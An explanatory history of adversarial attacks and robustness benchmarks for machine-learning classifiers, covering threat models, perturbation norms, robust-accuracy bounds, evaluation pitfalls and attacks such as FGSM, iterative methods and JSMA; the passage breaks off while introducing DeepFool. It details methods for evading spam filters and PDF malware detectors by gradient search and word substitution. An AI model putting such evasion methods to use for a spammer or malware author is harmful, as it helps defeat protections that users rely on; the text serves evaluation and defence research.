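# How adversarial attacks on machine learning became standard tests: benchmarks and attack suites from 2004 to 2026

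## What a robustness test measures

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to the model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. For example, a spammer might reword a message until the filter lets it through, or a researcher might change the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small to see and get a different label from an image classifier. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first work on such attacks to 2004 studies of spam filters. Since then, tests of how well models withstand attack have grown from one-off experiments into fixed suites, public leaderboards and benchmarks for language models. Most of the vocabulary of these tests comes from image classification, where researchers can state exactly what an attacker may change.

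### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, while its correct answer stays the same. If the alteration turns a handwritten 3 into a legible 8, a classifier that answers "8" is right, so the image is not an adversarial example. The alteration need not be the smallest one that works. Biggio and Roli consider that requirement a misconception left over from early work on deep networks, which looked for minimal changes to study how sensitive the networks were. A real attacker who could make larger changes would alter the input as much as the limits allowed to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

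A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change, including how large the changes may be. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute, since an attacker without limits could replace the image outright or flip bits in the model's weights.

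An attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one chosen label (a targeted attack). In malware detection, attackers usually care only about getting a malicious program classified as harmless.

A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its gradients, which show how the model's error changes as each input value goes up or down. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs or a substitute model. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker uses the probabilities the model assigns to each label, only the label it chooses, or a substitute. The attacker trains and attacks the substitute in the hope that the same altered images will fool the real target. Tests use white-box attacks by default. Carlini and colleagues take the reason from cryptography, where designers assume that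 the enemy knows the whole system except for a key that is easy to replace. A model that resists every white-box attack also resists the black-box ones, but resistance to black-box attacks does not guarantee resistance to white-box attacks.

### Norms and the perturbation budget

The last part of the threat model specifies the permitted changes, so it needs a measure of their size. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, which researchers usually scale so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Subtracting the original image from the altered one gives the perturbation δ, and a norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the threat model allows. The table lists four common norms. Its last two columns give each norm's value when 100 pixels of a grey-scale image shift by 0.1 each, and when one pixel changes from black to white.

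| Norm | What it measures | 100 pixels by 0.1 | 1 pixel by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of pixels changed | 100 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 10 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.1 | 1 |

A small ℓ0 budget lets the attacker change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Attacks under ℓ1 also tend to change a few pixels strongly, which Biggio and Roli compare to salt-and-pepper noise, while ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks spread a faint blur over the whole image. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε.

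The most familiar budget is an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255. Image files commonly store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, uses this budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger images of ImageNet. It also uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which allows quite different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit, but an attacker who uses the whole ℓ2 budget on a single value can change it by 127 steps instead of 8.

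Researchers choose ε so that no permitted change should alter an image's correct label. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is too large because the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. Carlini and colleagues use this as a sanity check. If a defence scores better than guessing at that budget, the test is faulty. Even at sensible budgets, the norms only approximate human perception. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use three of them in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but concede that none measures perceived similarity perfectly. Real attackers also don't have to stay within these limits. Resistance to small norm-bounded changes is best read as a minimum requirement, since a model that lacks it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, who may also defeat a model that has it.

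### Robust accuracy and its bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every allowed change. For a classifier f and N test images x₁ to x_N with correct labels y₁ to y_N,

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\varepsilon}(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and x + δ must itself be a valid image. At ε = 0 the formula gives ordinary accuracy, which the literature calls clean accuracy.

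Robustness is hard to test because it must hold for every permitted change to an input. Random sampling works well for measuring ordinary accuracy but is nearly useless here. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. An attacker, however, searches for that failure deliberately. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) likewise argues for measuring performance on worst-case inputs wherever a failure could be catastrophic. Testing every permitted input is also impossible, because a single CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 17 possible settings each, and the number of permitted versions is 3,780 digits long.

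Proofs show that checking a network can be hard even for a method that exploits its structure. Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once the state of every unit is known, the network is a linear function and easy to check, but n units can have as many as 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm for it that stays fast as the problem grows. Drawing on that proof, *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that it is hard to find the worst perturbation when each input value may move within a fixed interval, which is the ℓ∞ case. Approximating the answer is also hard in general. *Towards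 Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest ℓ1 change that fools a network of n neurons, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. These are worst-case results, so particular networks may still be easy to check, and some small ones are.

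In practice, researchers run an attack a, a search procedure that takes an image x and returns one permitted altered version, a(x). If the model misclassifies a(x), then a(x) is an adversarial example, which anyone can confirm by running the model on it. If the attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed one because it took too few steps or because the defence made the gradients useless as a guide. A failed attack alone doesn't show which is the case. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, which may be much lower.

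Certified methods prove that no change within the perturbation budget can alter the network's answer for a given image. Weng and colleagues take each ReLU that could be either active or inactive within that budget and bound its output between two straight lines. They carry these bounds through the network layer by layer to get a range for each class score. If the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the image is certified. If the ranges overlap, the image may still be robust, because the bounds are looser than the network's actual behaviour. The share of test images that are certified is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

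Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured the gap between the upper bound on accuracy from attacks and the lower bound from certificates, using networks small enough for an exact answer. They encoded the state of each undecided ReLU as a 0-or-1 variable and used a solver to either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists. For one classifier of handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, accuracy was 60.8% under a strong gradient attack, but the exact figure was 51.0%, and the best earlier certificate guaranteed only 37.5%. For a network of the same design trained and tested with a budget of 0.1, the three figures were much closer, at 95.9%, 95.6% and 94.2%.

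Exact checking was quick here partly because the training method had made these networks easy to verify. A network of the same design trained on adversarial examples instead took almost forty times as long per image at the 0.1 budget, and the solver ran out of time on some images. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their ranking because, they argue, attacks usually give a closer estimate of true robustness. Any error in their scores therefore overstates the defence's robustness.

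### Ten images and two attacks

Suppose a model classifies images 1 to 9 of a ten-image test set correctly and gets image 10 wrong even without an attack. Attack A makes it misclassify images 1 to 4, and attack B makes it misclassify images 3 to 6.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
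| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 50% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 50% |
| Worst case | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 30% |

Measured robust accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, and the average of the two is 50% as well. But an attacker who has both methods needs only one of them to work on any given image, and then just three images survive. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each image by its worst attack before averaging over images:

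$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big],$$

where 𝒜 is the set of attacks. The position of the minimum matters. Outside the sum it would pick the strongest single attack and return 50%; inside, it returns 30%. They add that in practice the two are often close. And 30% is still an upper bound, since all anyone knows about images 7, 8 and 9 is that two searches failed on them. If a certificate covered image 7 and no other, the true figure would lie somewhere between 10% and 30%.

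Averaging over attacks can also raise a model's score when the testing is worse. If a third attack has a bug in its code and never fools the model, including it raises the average from 50% to 63%, although the model is no safer. Averaging can also reverse the ranking of two models. If a second model also classifies nine images correctly before the attacks, and both attacks fool it on the same five, its average is 40%, below the first model's 50%. Yet the second model classifies four images correctly under both attacks, while the first classifies only three.

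DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform for comparing attacks and defences, gave its highest "average security" on CIFAR-10 to a defence called NAT. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, replied that actual attacks had already left NAT with lower accuracy than another defence under every measure of distortion. Besides averaging over attacks, DEEPSEC had trained its copy of the other defence incorrectly and built its attacks against undefended models. The platform also averaged over threat models. Carlini explained that a resulting score of 60% would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time when picking a norm at random and then picking at random from the attacks available for that norm, which no attacker would do.

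Papers that report attack success rate instead of accuracy bring in another source of confusion, the denominator. Dong and colleagues divide an untargeted attack's successes by the number of images the model had right beforehand, so attack A scores 4/9, or 44%, and this does not add up to 100% with the 50% accuracy. For targeted attacks they divide by all the images. (For language models, the rate depends further on who or what judges that an attack has succeeded.)

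### Curves, suites, benchmarks and leaderboards

Each of these figures applies to a single perturbation budget, ε. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against ε, starting at clean accuracy and falling as the budget grows. Evaluators usually draw it by searching for the smallest perturbation of each image that fools the model. The curve's height at ε is the share of images that need a perturbation larger than ε. The search may find a perturbation larger than the true minimum, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. If the measured curve levels off above zero however large the budget, the attack is failing to find perturbations that exist.

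Curves for different models can cross, and the ranking at one budget is then a poor guide to the ranking at another. Dong and colleagues reported such reversals in 2019, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues found in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) that they were common. When ε was moved away from the usual reference value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two under ℓ∞. Dong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. Two defences may both end at zero accuracy, but one that takes 100 steps to break requires more work from the attacker than one that takes 10.

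The terms for these tests are easily confused. An attack is a single search procedure with its settings. An attack suite is a fixed set of attacks run together, and an input counts as broken if any of them succeeds. The best-known suite is AutoAttack, from 2020. A benchmark adds the test images, the threat model, the scoring rule and often conditions on which models may enter, so that different laboratories can get comparable results. A leaderboard is the published ranking of those results. Croce and colleagues provide a benchmark and a leaderboard, and use AutoAttack as the suite. If an outside attack has pushed a model's accuracy lower, they list that figure too. Most benchmarks compare models under fixed attacks, but *AttackBench* (2024) ranks attacks by their effectiveness and the computation they require against a common set of models.

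## 2004 to 2013: spam filters, malware detectors and the first test procedures

The first attacks that researchers studied were on spam filters, many of which were linear classifiers. A linear filter gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail. It blocks a message if the total weight of the words is above a threshold. A spammer can lower the total by misspelling a word with a positive weight, so that the filter no longer recognises it, or by adding a word with a negative weight.

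### Evading a linear filter

Biggio's 2025 keynote slides include an example with a threshold of zero, in which the spammer misspells "start" and "bang" and adds the word "campus".

| Word | Weight | Original message | Altered message |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| bang | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| portfolio | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| winner | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| year | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| university | −3 | 0 | 0 |
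| campus | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | | +6 (spam) | −1 (legitimate) |

Neither trick is enough alone here, since the misspellings leave the score at +3 and "campus" leaves it at +2. But a spammer who knows the weights needs only two changes instead of three. Adding both "campus" and "university" also brings the score to −1, without changing the sales pitch.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game in which every change to a message has a cost and the spammer earns a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through. The filter used naive Bayes, a method that weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message past the filter, and gives up if those changes would cost more than the message earns. Finding that set is NP-hard when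 changes differ in cost, but a good approximation is quick to compute. If every added word costs the same, the spammer starts with the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail.

They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, and let the spammer add up to 20 words. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, it missed 408. Dalvi and colleagues then built a second filter that accounts for the spammer's strategy by estimating how likely it is that each incoming message is a disguised version of another. This filter missed 93 spam messages when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms.

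Those two figures apply only to a spammer who still expects the original filter. In a further experiment, where both sides kept adapting over many rounds, the second kind of filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and then they looked harmless again.

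Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that the spammer knows every weight. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered this unrealistic and gave their attacker only the filter's verdicts, which a real spammer could collect by sending messages to a test account. The attacker starts with the spam to be sent and a legitimate message that the filter accepts, then edits the legitimate message to make it more like the spam. Each edit either removes one difference or replaces two differences with a single new one, and the attacker keeps it if the filter still accepts the message. Lowd and Meek proved that when no further edit works, the message differs from the original spam by at most twice as many words as necessary to pass the filter. The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the whole filter, which would be much harder because even determining whether a given word can ever affect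 the verdict is NP-complete.

They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. With a list of 23,000 English words, the attacker needed a median of 23 changed words and 261,000 queries against naive Bayes, and 10 words and 119,000 queries against a maximum-entropy filter, which learns its weights differently. Using only the 1,000 most common words cut the queries to 25,000 and 10,000 but raised the number of changed words to 34 and 12. The attack never used more than one and a half times the minimum number of changes. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the filter's classification, which were 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy.

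### A taxonomy of attacks

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno and colleagues asked more generally what an attacker might do to a learning system, and their taxonomy of attacks became the standard one. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) describes the taxonomy and its later extensions along three dimensions.

| Property | Possible values |
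|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker interferes with learning, usually through the training data. Exploratory: the attacker changes only what the trained model receives. |
| Security violation | Integrity: malicious inputs get through. Availability: legitimate users lose access. Privacy: confidential information leaks out. |
| Specificity | Targeted: the attack concerns one or a few particular inputs. Indiscriminate: it concerns a wide set of them. |

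Disguising spam is an exploratory, indiscriminate attack on integrity. Using a fake fingerprint to log in as a particular person is also an exploratory attack on integrity, but a targeted one. Slipping doctored traffic into the training data of a network intrusion detector, so that the detector later accepts real intrusions, is a causative attack. Researchers now usually call exploratory attacks on integrity "evasion", which includes adversarial examples, and causative attacks "poisoning". "Targeted" can also mean aiming at one chosen wrong label, but Biggio and Roli avoid that sense to prevent confusion.

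### Are nonlinear detectors safer?

By 2010 the weakness of linear filters was well known, and more researchers were coming to think that nonlinear classifiers might resist evasion. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov found evidence for this in tests of a detector of malicious PDF files. The most aggressive attack they could devise succeeded on 50% of malicious files against a linear classifier but on only 0.025% against a nonlinear one, a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. This kind of classifier scores a file by its similarity to certain training examples, and the similarity fades with distance, so no feature has a fixed weight. Šrndić and Laskov said they had no rigorous explanation for the result, but they suspected that an attacker would have to invert a complicated mathematical transformation to know what to change.

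Biggio and Roli's objection is that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for nonlinear ones. Its failure therefore showed little about how the RBF classifier would fare against an attack designed for it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, designed one, and Šrndić and Laskov were among the co-authors. Suppose that the detector gives a file with features x a score g(x) and calls it malicious if the score is zero or higher. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker solves

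$$x^*=\arg\min_x\ g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}\ \text{ and }\ x\ge x^0 .$$

Here d measures how far the file has changed and d_max is the perturbation budget. The last condition applies to PDF files, where objects are easy to add but hard to remove without corrupting the file. The attacker pushes the score as low as possible instead of stopping just below zero, because the defender could move the threshold slightly and catch a file that barely passes.

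The attack finds its way by gradient descent. It computes the gradient of g at the current file, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, moves back to the edge of the permitted region if the step went too far, and repeats until the score stops improving. For a linear classifier the gradient is the list of weights and is the same everywhere, so the method reduces to the old trick of adding the most innocent features first. For the RBF classifier it is

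$$\nabla g(x)=-2\gamma\sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2}(x-x_i),$$

where x_i is a training file, y_i is +1 if that file is malicious and −1 if it is legitimate, α_i is its learned importance, and γ sets how fast similarity fades. A step against this gradient moves the file away from nearby malicious examples and towards nearby legitimate ones. The attacker can compute it directly and has no need to invert anything.

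Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files and randomly split them into equal training and test sets five times. Their detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's internal structure. The attacker's budget was the number of keywords it could add, from 0 to 50. They measured the share of malicious files the detector missed when its threshold allowed false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files. They ran each attack with full knowledge of the detector and again with limited knowledge, where the attacker trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the real detector and attacked the substitute.

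Adding five to ten keywords was enough to evade the linear SVM almost every time. The RBF SVM was harder to evade, but it also missed more and more files as the number of keywords allowed increased. Neural networks with one hidden layer at first seemed much more robust than either SVM because their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps on most files.

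Biggio and colleagues had prepared for this with a second version of the attack, which adds a term called mimicry to the objective. The term rewards resemblance to known legitimate files, so the search has a direction even where the score is flat. Mimicry made the attack slower against the linear SVM but clearly more successful against the RBF SVM, and it helped even more against the neural networks. Most of the networks' apparent advantage had come from the weakness of the first search. Without mimicry, attacks with limited knowledge did only slightly worse than those with full knowledge.

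These detectors used keyword counts, whereas Šrndić and Laskov's had used the hierarchical structure of the document, so the experiment did not directly retest the 0.025% figure. But it undermined their explanation, because a nonlinear transformation did little to stop an attacker who follows the gradient. In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov themselves used the gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, later researchers used the same kind of optimisation against executable programs and deep networks that classify images.

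The attack returns only a list of feature values, and the attacker still has to produce a working file that has them. This is simple for keyword counts, because an attacker can insert comments or extra pages. Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that it is much harder for some other features, such as counts of short byte sequences.

### Attacks of rising strength

The PDF experiment followed a general procedure that Biggio, Fumera and Roli had developed for testing classifiers before deployment. Ordinary testing assumes that future data will resemble the data already collected, which stops being true once someone attacks the system. The designer therefore first writes down the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and derives the best attack strategy from these. The designer then works out how that strategy would change the training data, the test data or both, builds data sets with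 those changes, and measures the classifier's performance on them. Repeating this with increasingly strong attacks gives a security evaluation curve, the forerunner of the robustness curve.

They tried the procedure on eight linear spam filters, each pairing one of two learning methods with a vocabulary of 1,000 to 20,000 words. They trained the filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000 by date. The simulated spammer knew all the filter's weights and could add or disguise up to a fixed number of words per message. The score was the share of spam caught, averaged over the thresholds at which a filter blocks no more than 10% of legitimate mail. The eight filters performed almost equally well without an attack, but their scores differed widely under attack, and a logistic regression filter with 20,000 words did best at every attack strength. All eight scores fell to zero once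 the spammer could change between 30 and 50 words.

For linear filters, these curves are exact within the threat model. The spammer can lower the score as much as possible by going through the words from largest to smallest absolute weight and changing each one that helps until the budget runs out. A gradient search on a nonlinear model is not guaranteed to find the best attack, as the neural networks in the PDF experiment showed. The spam test was somewhat idealised because it altered lists of words rather than actual emails.

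Biggio, Fumera and Roli also tested a login system that combined face and fingerprint recognition. They found that faking one of the two could be enough to get in, although many people believed an impostor would have to fake both. At a setting where the system normally accepts one impostor in 1,000, a perfect copy of the face alone raised the rate to 10%, and a perfect copy of the fingerprint alone to about 70%. They conceded that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic. In a third test, the attacker poisoned the training data of a network intrusion detector. Of the two settings compared, the one that performed slightly better without an attack performed worse when only about 1% of the training data was malicious.

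### When did the field begin?

Biggio and Roli begin the field's history with Dalvi and colleagues. They complain that a growing number of deep learning papers implicitly date it to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues published *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. Biggio and Roli have a stake in the question, since much of the overlooked work is their own, but the record supports their main point. By 2014, researchers had published attacks, a taxonomy and a test procedure, and had been holding workshops on the subject since at least 2007.

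Much of the method in Szegedy and colleagues' paper also had precedents. They used the L-BFGS optimisation method to look for the smallest change to an image that alters a network's answer. Dalvi and colleagues had already looked for the change that gets a message past a filter with the least effort, and Biggio and colleagues had used gradients to attack nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks. Biggio and Roli also claim the first experiment in which attacks built on a substitute model worked on the real target, though both models used the same learning algorithm.

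Szegedy and colleagues' new finding was that deep networks for recognising objects fail on changes that people can barely see. By contrast, a reader can easily spot "b4ng" in an email, and in one of Biggio and colleagues' demonstrations on handwritten digits, which used the mimicry term, the altered 3 looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what networks learn, not to study security, and they expected that changing the answer would take visible changes to the object or its background. Biggio and Roli accept that the discovery was independent and surprising.

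In its experiment on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the 2013 paper attacks what it describes as a linear SVM. Its nonlinear results are all on PDF files. Biggio and Roli therefore claim too much when they credit it with the first adversarial examples against nonlinear classifiers on MNIST.

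## 2013 to 2017: attacks on deep networks and the fall of defensive distillation

Between 2013 and 2016, researchers published several white-box attacks on deep image classifiers. They also proposed defences, and one called defensive distillation seemed to work almost perfectly until Carlini and Wagner broke it in 2016.

All of these attacks use backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks. Training computes how the network's loss, a measure of its error on a given label, changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, and adjusts the image. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the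 label.

### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation r that makes a classifier f give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

$$\min_r\ \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l\ \text{ and }\ x+r\in[0,1]^m,$$

where m is the number of pixel values. The condition on the label gives an optimiser no direction to follow, because it either holds or fails. They therefore replaced it with the loss for label l:

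$$\min_r\ c\,\|r\|_2+\mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

The constant c multiplies the size of the perturbation, so a higher c penalizes large perturbations more. L-BFGS, which can keep every pixel value within its valid range, solves the problem for a series of c values. If c is too high, the image barely changes and keeps its label, and if it is too low, the perturbation is larger than necessary. The closest adversarial image therefore comes from the largest c that works, although the paper specifies the smallest. The result is only approximate, because the loss of a deep network has many local minima where the search can stop.

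Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried on every network. They made AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a random selection of images as ostriches with an average change of 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. For small networks with two hidden layers, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, an average change of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the networks still classified about half of them correctly.

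They also split the MNIST training images in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. Adversarial examples made for the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. Transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples to fool other networks, later helped to break defensive distillation.

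### The fast gradient sign method

The L-BFGS attack was too slow to run thousands of times during training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). If the perturbation η is small, the loss J is close to a linear function:

$$J(x+\eta,y)\approx J(x,y)+\sum_i \eta_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}.$$

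Each term in the sum involves one pixel value, and an ℓ∞ budget lets each value move by up to ε regardless of the others. To raise the loss as much as possible, the attacker moves every value by the full ε, upwards where its derivative is positive and downwards where it is negative:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

The approximate loss then grows by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Computing the gradient takes one pass of backpropagation.

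A linear classifier shows how tiny changes add up. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05 and adds the results to get a score. The image scores +2, which corresponds to 88% confidence in the correct label. With ε = 8/255, changing one value can shift the score by only 0.0016. But if every change pushes the score down, the total shift is 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8. The score falls to −2.8, and confidence in the correct label drops to about 6%. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by less than 0.1.

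Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, a property that also makes them easier to train. Earlier accounts had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple attack as evidence for their view.

Their main tests used MNIST with ε = 0.25. They thought this large budget reasonable because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and people can still read the altered digits. The softmax classifier in the table is a linear model, and a maxout network is a neural network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

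| Model and data | Training | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, MNIST | ordinary | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout, MNIST | ordinary | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout, MNIST | with random changes of ±ε | 0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout, MNIST | adversarial | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Convolutional maxout, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Adversarial training gave equal weight to the loss on each ordinary image and the loss on an FGSM version of it, generated afresh against the network's current state. This also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits. A larger maxout network's test error on them fell from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% over five runs. Training on random noise gave almost no protection.

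The 17.9% figure made the defence look stronger than it was, as the paper's own transfer test showed. Examples made for the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, more often than examples made with full knowledge of the trained network. A white-box attacker could have used those same images, so the single-step attack was missing adversarial examples within the budget.

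### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and recomputed the gradient each time. Their basic iterative method starts at x₀ = x and computes

$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k,y)\big)\big\}.$$

The Clip function moves any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, back to the nearest permitted value. They set α to one brightness step and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations, with ε also in brightness steps. A budget of 8 therefore takes 10 iterations and a budget of 16 takes 20, each with its own pass of backpropagation. (Projected gradient descent, the standard attack of later years, follows the same procedure but usually starts from a random point within the budget.)

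ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted version that aims for the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

They ran all three attacks against a pre-trained Inception v3 classifier on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, varying ε from 2 to 128. FGSM halved the accuracy at the smallest ε, but accuracy then stayed about the same until ε reached 32. It approached zero only near 128, where people could no longer recognise the images either. The basic iterative method caused more errors than FGSM when ε was below 48, and the least-likely-class version caused the network to misclassify most images even when ε was fairly small. A tester who used only FGSM would have concluded that Inception v3 withstood attacks at an ε of 32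 about as well as at 2.

They also printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone, without precisely controlling the lighting or camera angle. A large fraction of the photographed images still fooled the network, although the attack did not account for the printer or camera.

### The saliency-map attack

FGSM and its iterated version change nearly every pixel slightly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, instead changed a few pixels by a lot, which suits an ℓ0 budget. Their Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, measures how each pixel affects each of the network's outputs. In Carlini and Wagner's restatement, it considers pixels p and q in pairs and computes

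$$\alpha_{pq}=\sum_{i\in\{p,q\}}\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i},\qquad \beta_{pq}=\sum_{i\in\{p,q\}}\sum_{j\ne t}\frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Here Z_j is the logit of class j, the raw score that the network's last layer converts into a probability, and t is the target class. The attack considers only pixel pairs that raise the target's logit (α > 0) and lower the sum of the other logits (β < 0), and picks the pair with the largest −αβ. In the MNIST tests, it sets both pixels to full brightness. It then recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the network gives the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

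Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits. The attack produced the chosen wrong label in 97.10% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of an MNIST image's 784. Each image took less than a second. But the computation grows with the number of pairs of pixels, and a 299 × 299 colour image would require about 69 billion operations per step. Carlini and Wagner couldn't run the attack on images of that size and recorded it as failing on every ImageNet image.

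### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, returned to the search for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation, but without a target label. For a linear classifier with two classes and a score f(x) = w·x + b, the answer is exact. The shortest route to the boundary, where the score is zero, runs at right angles to it:

$$r=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w .$$

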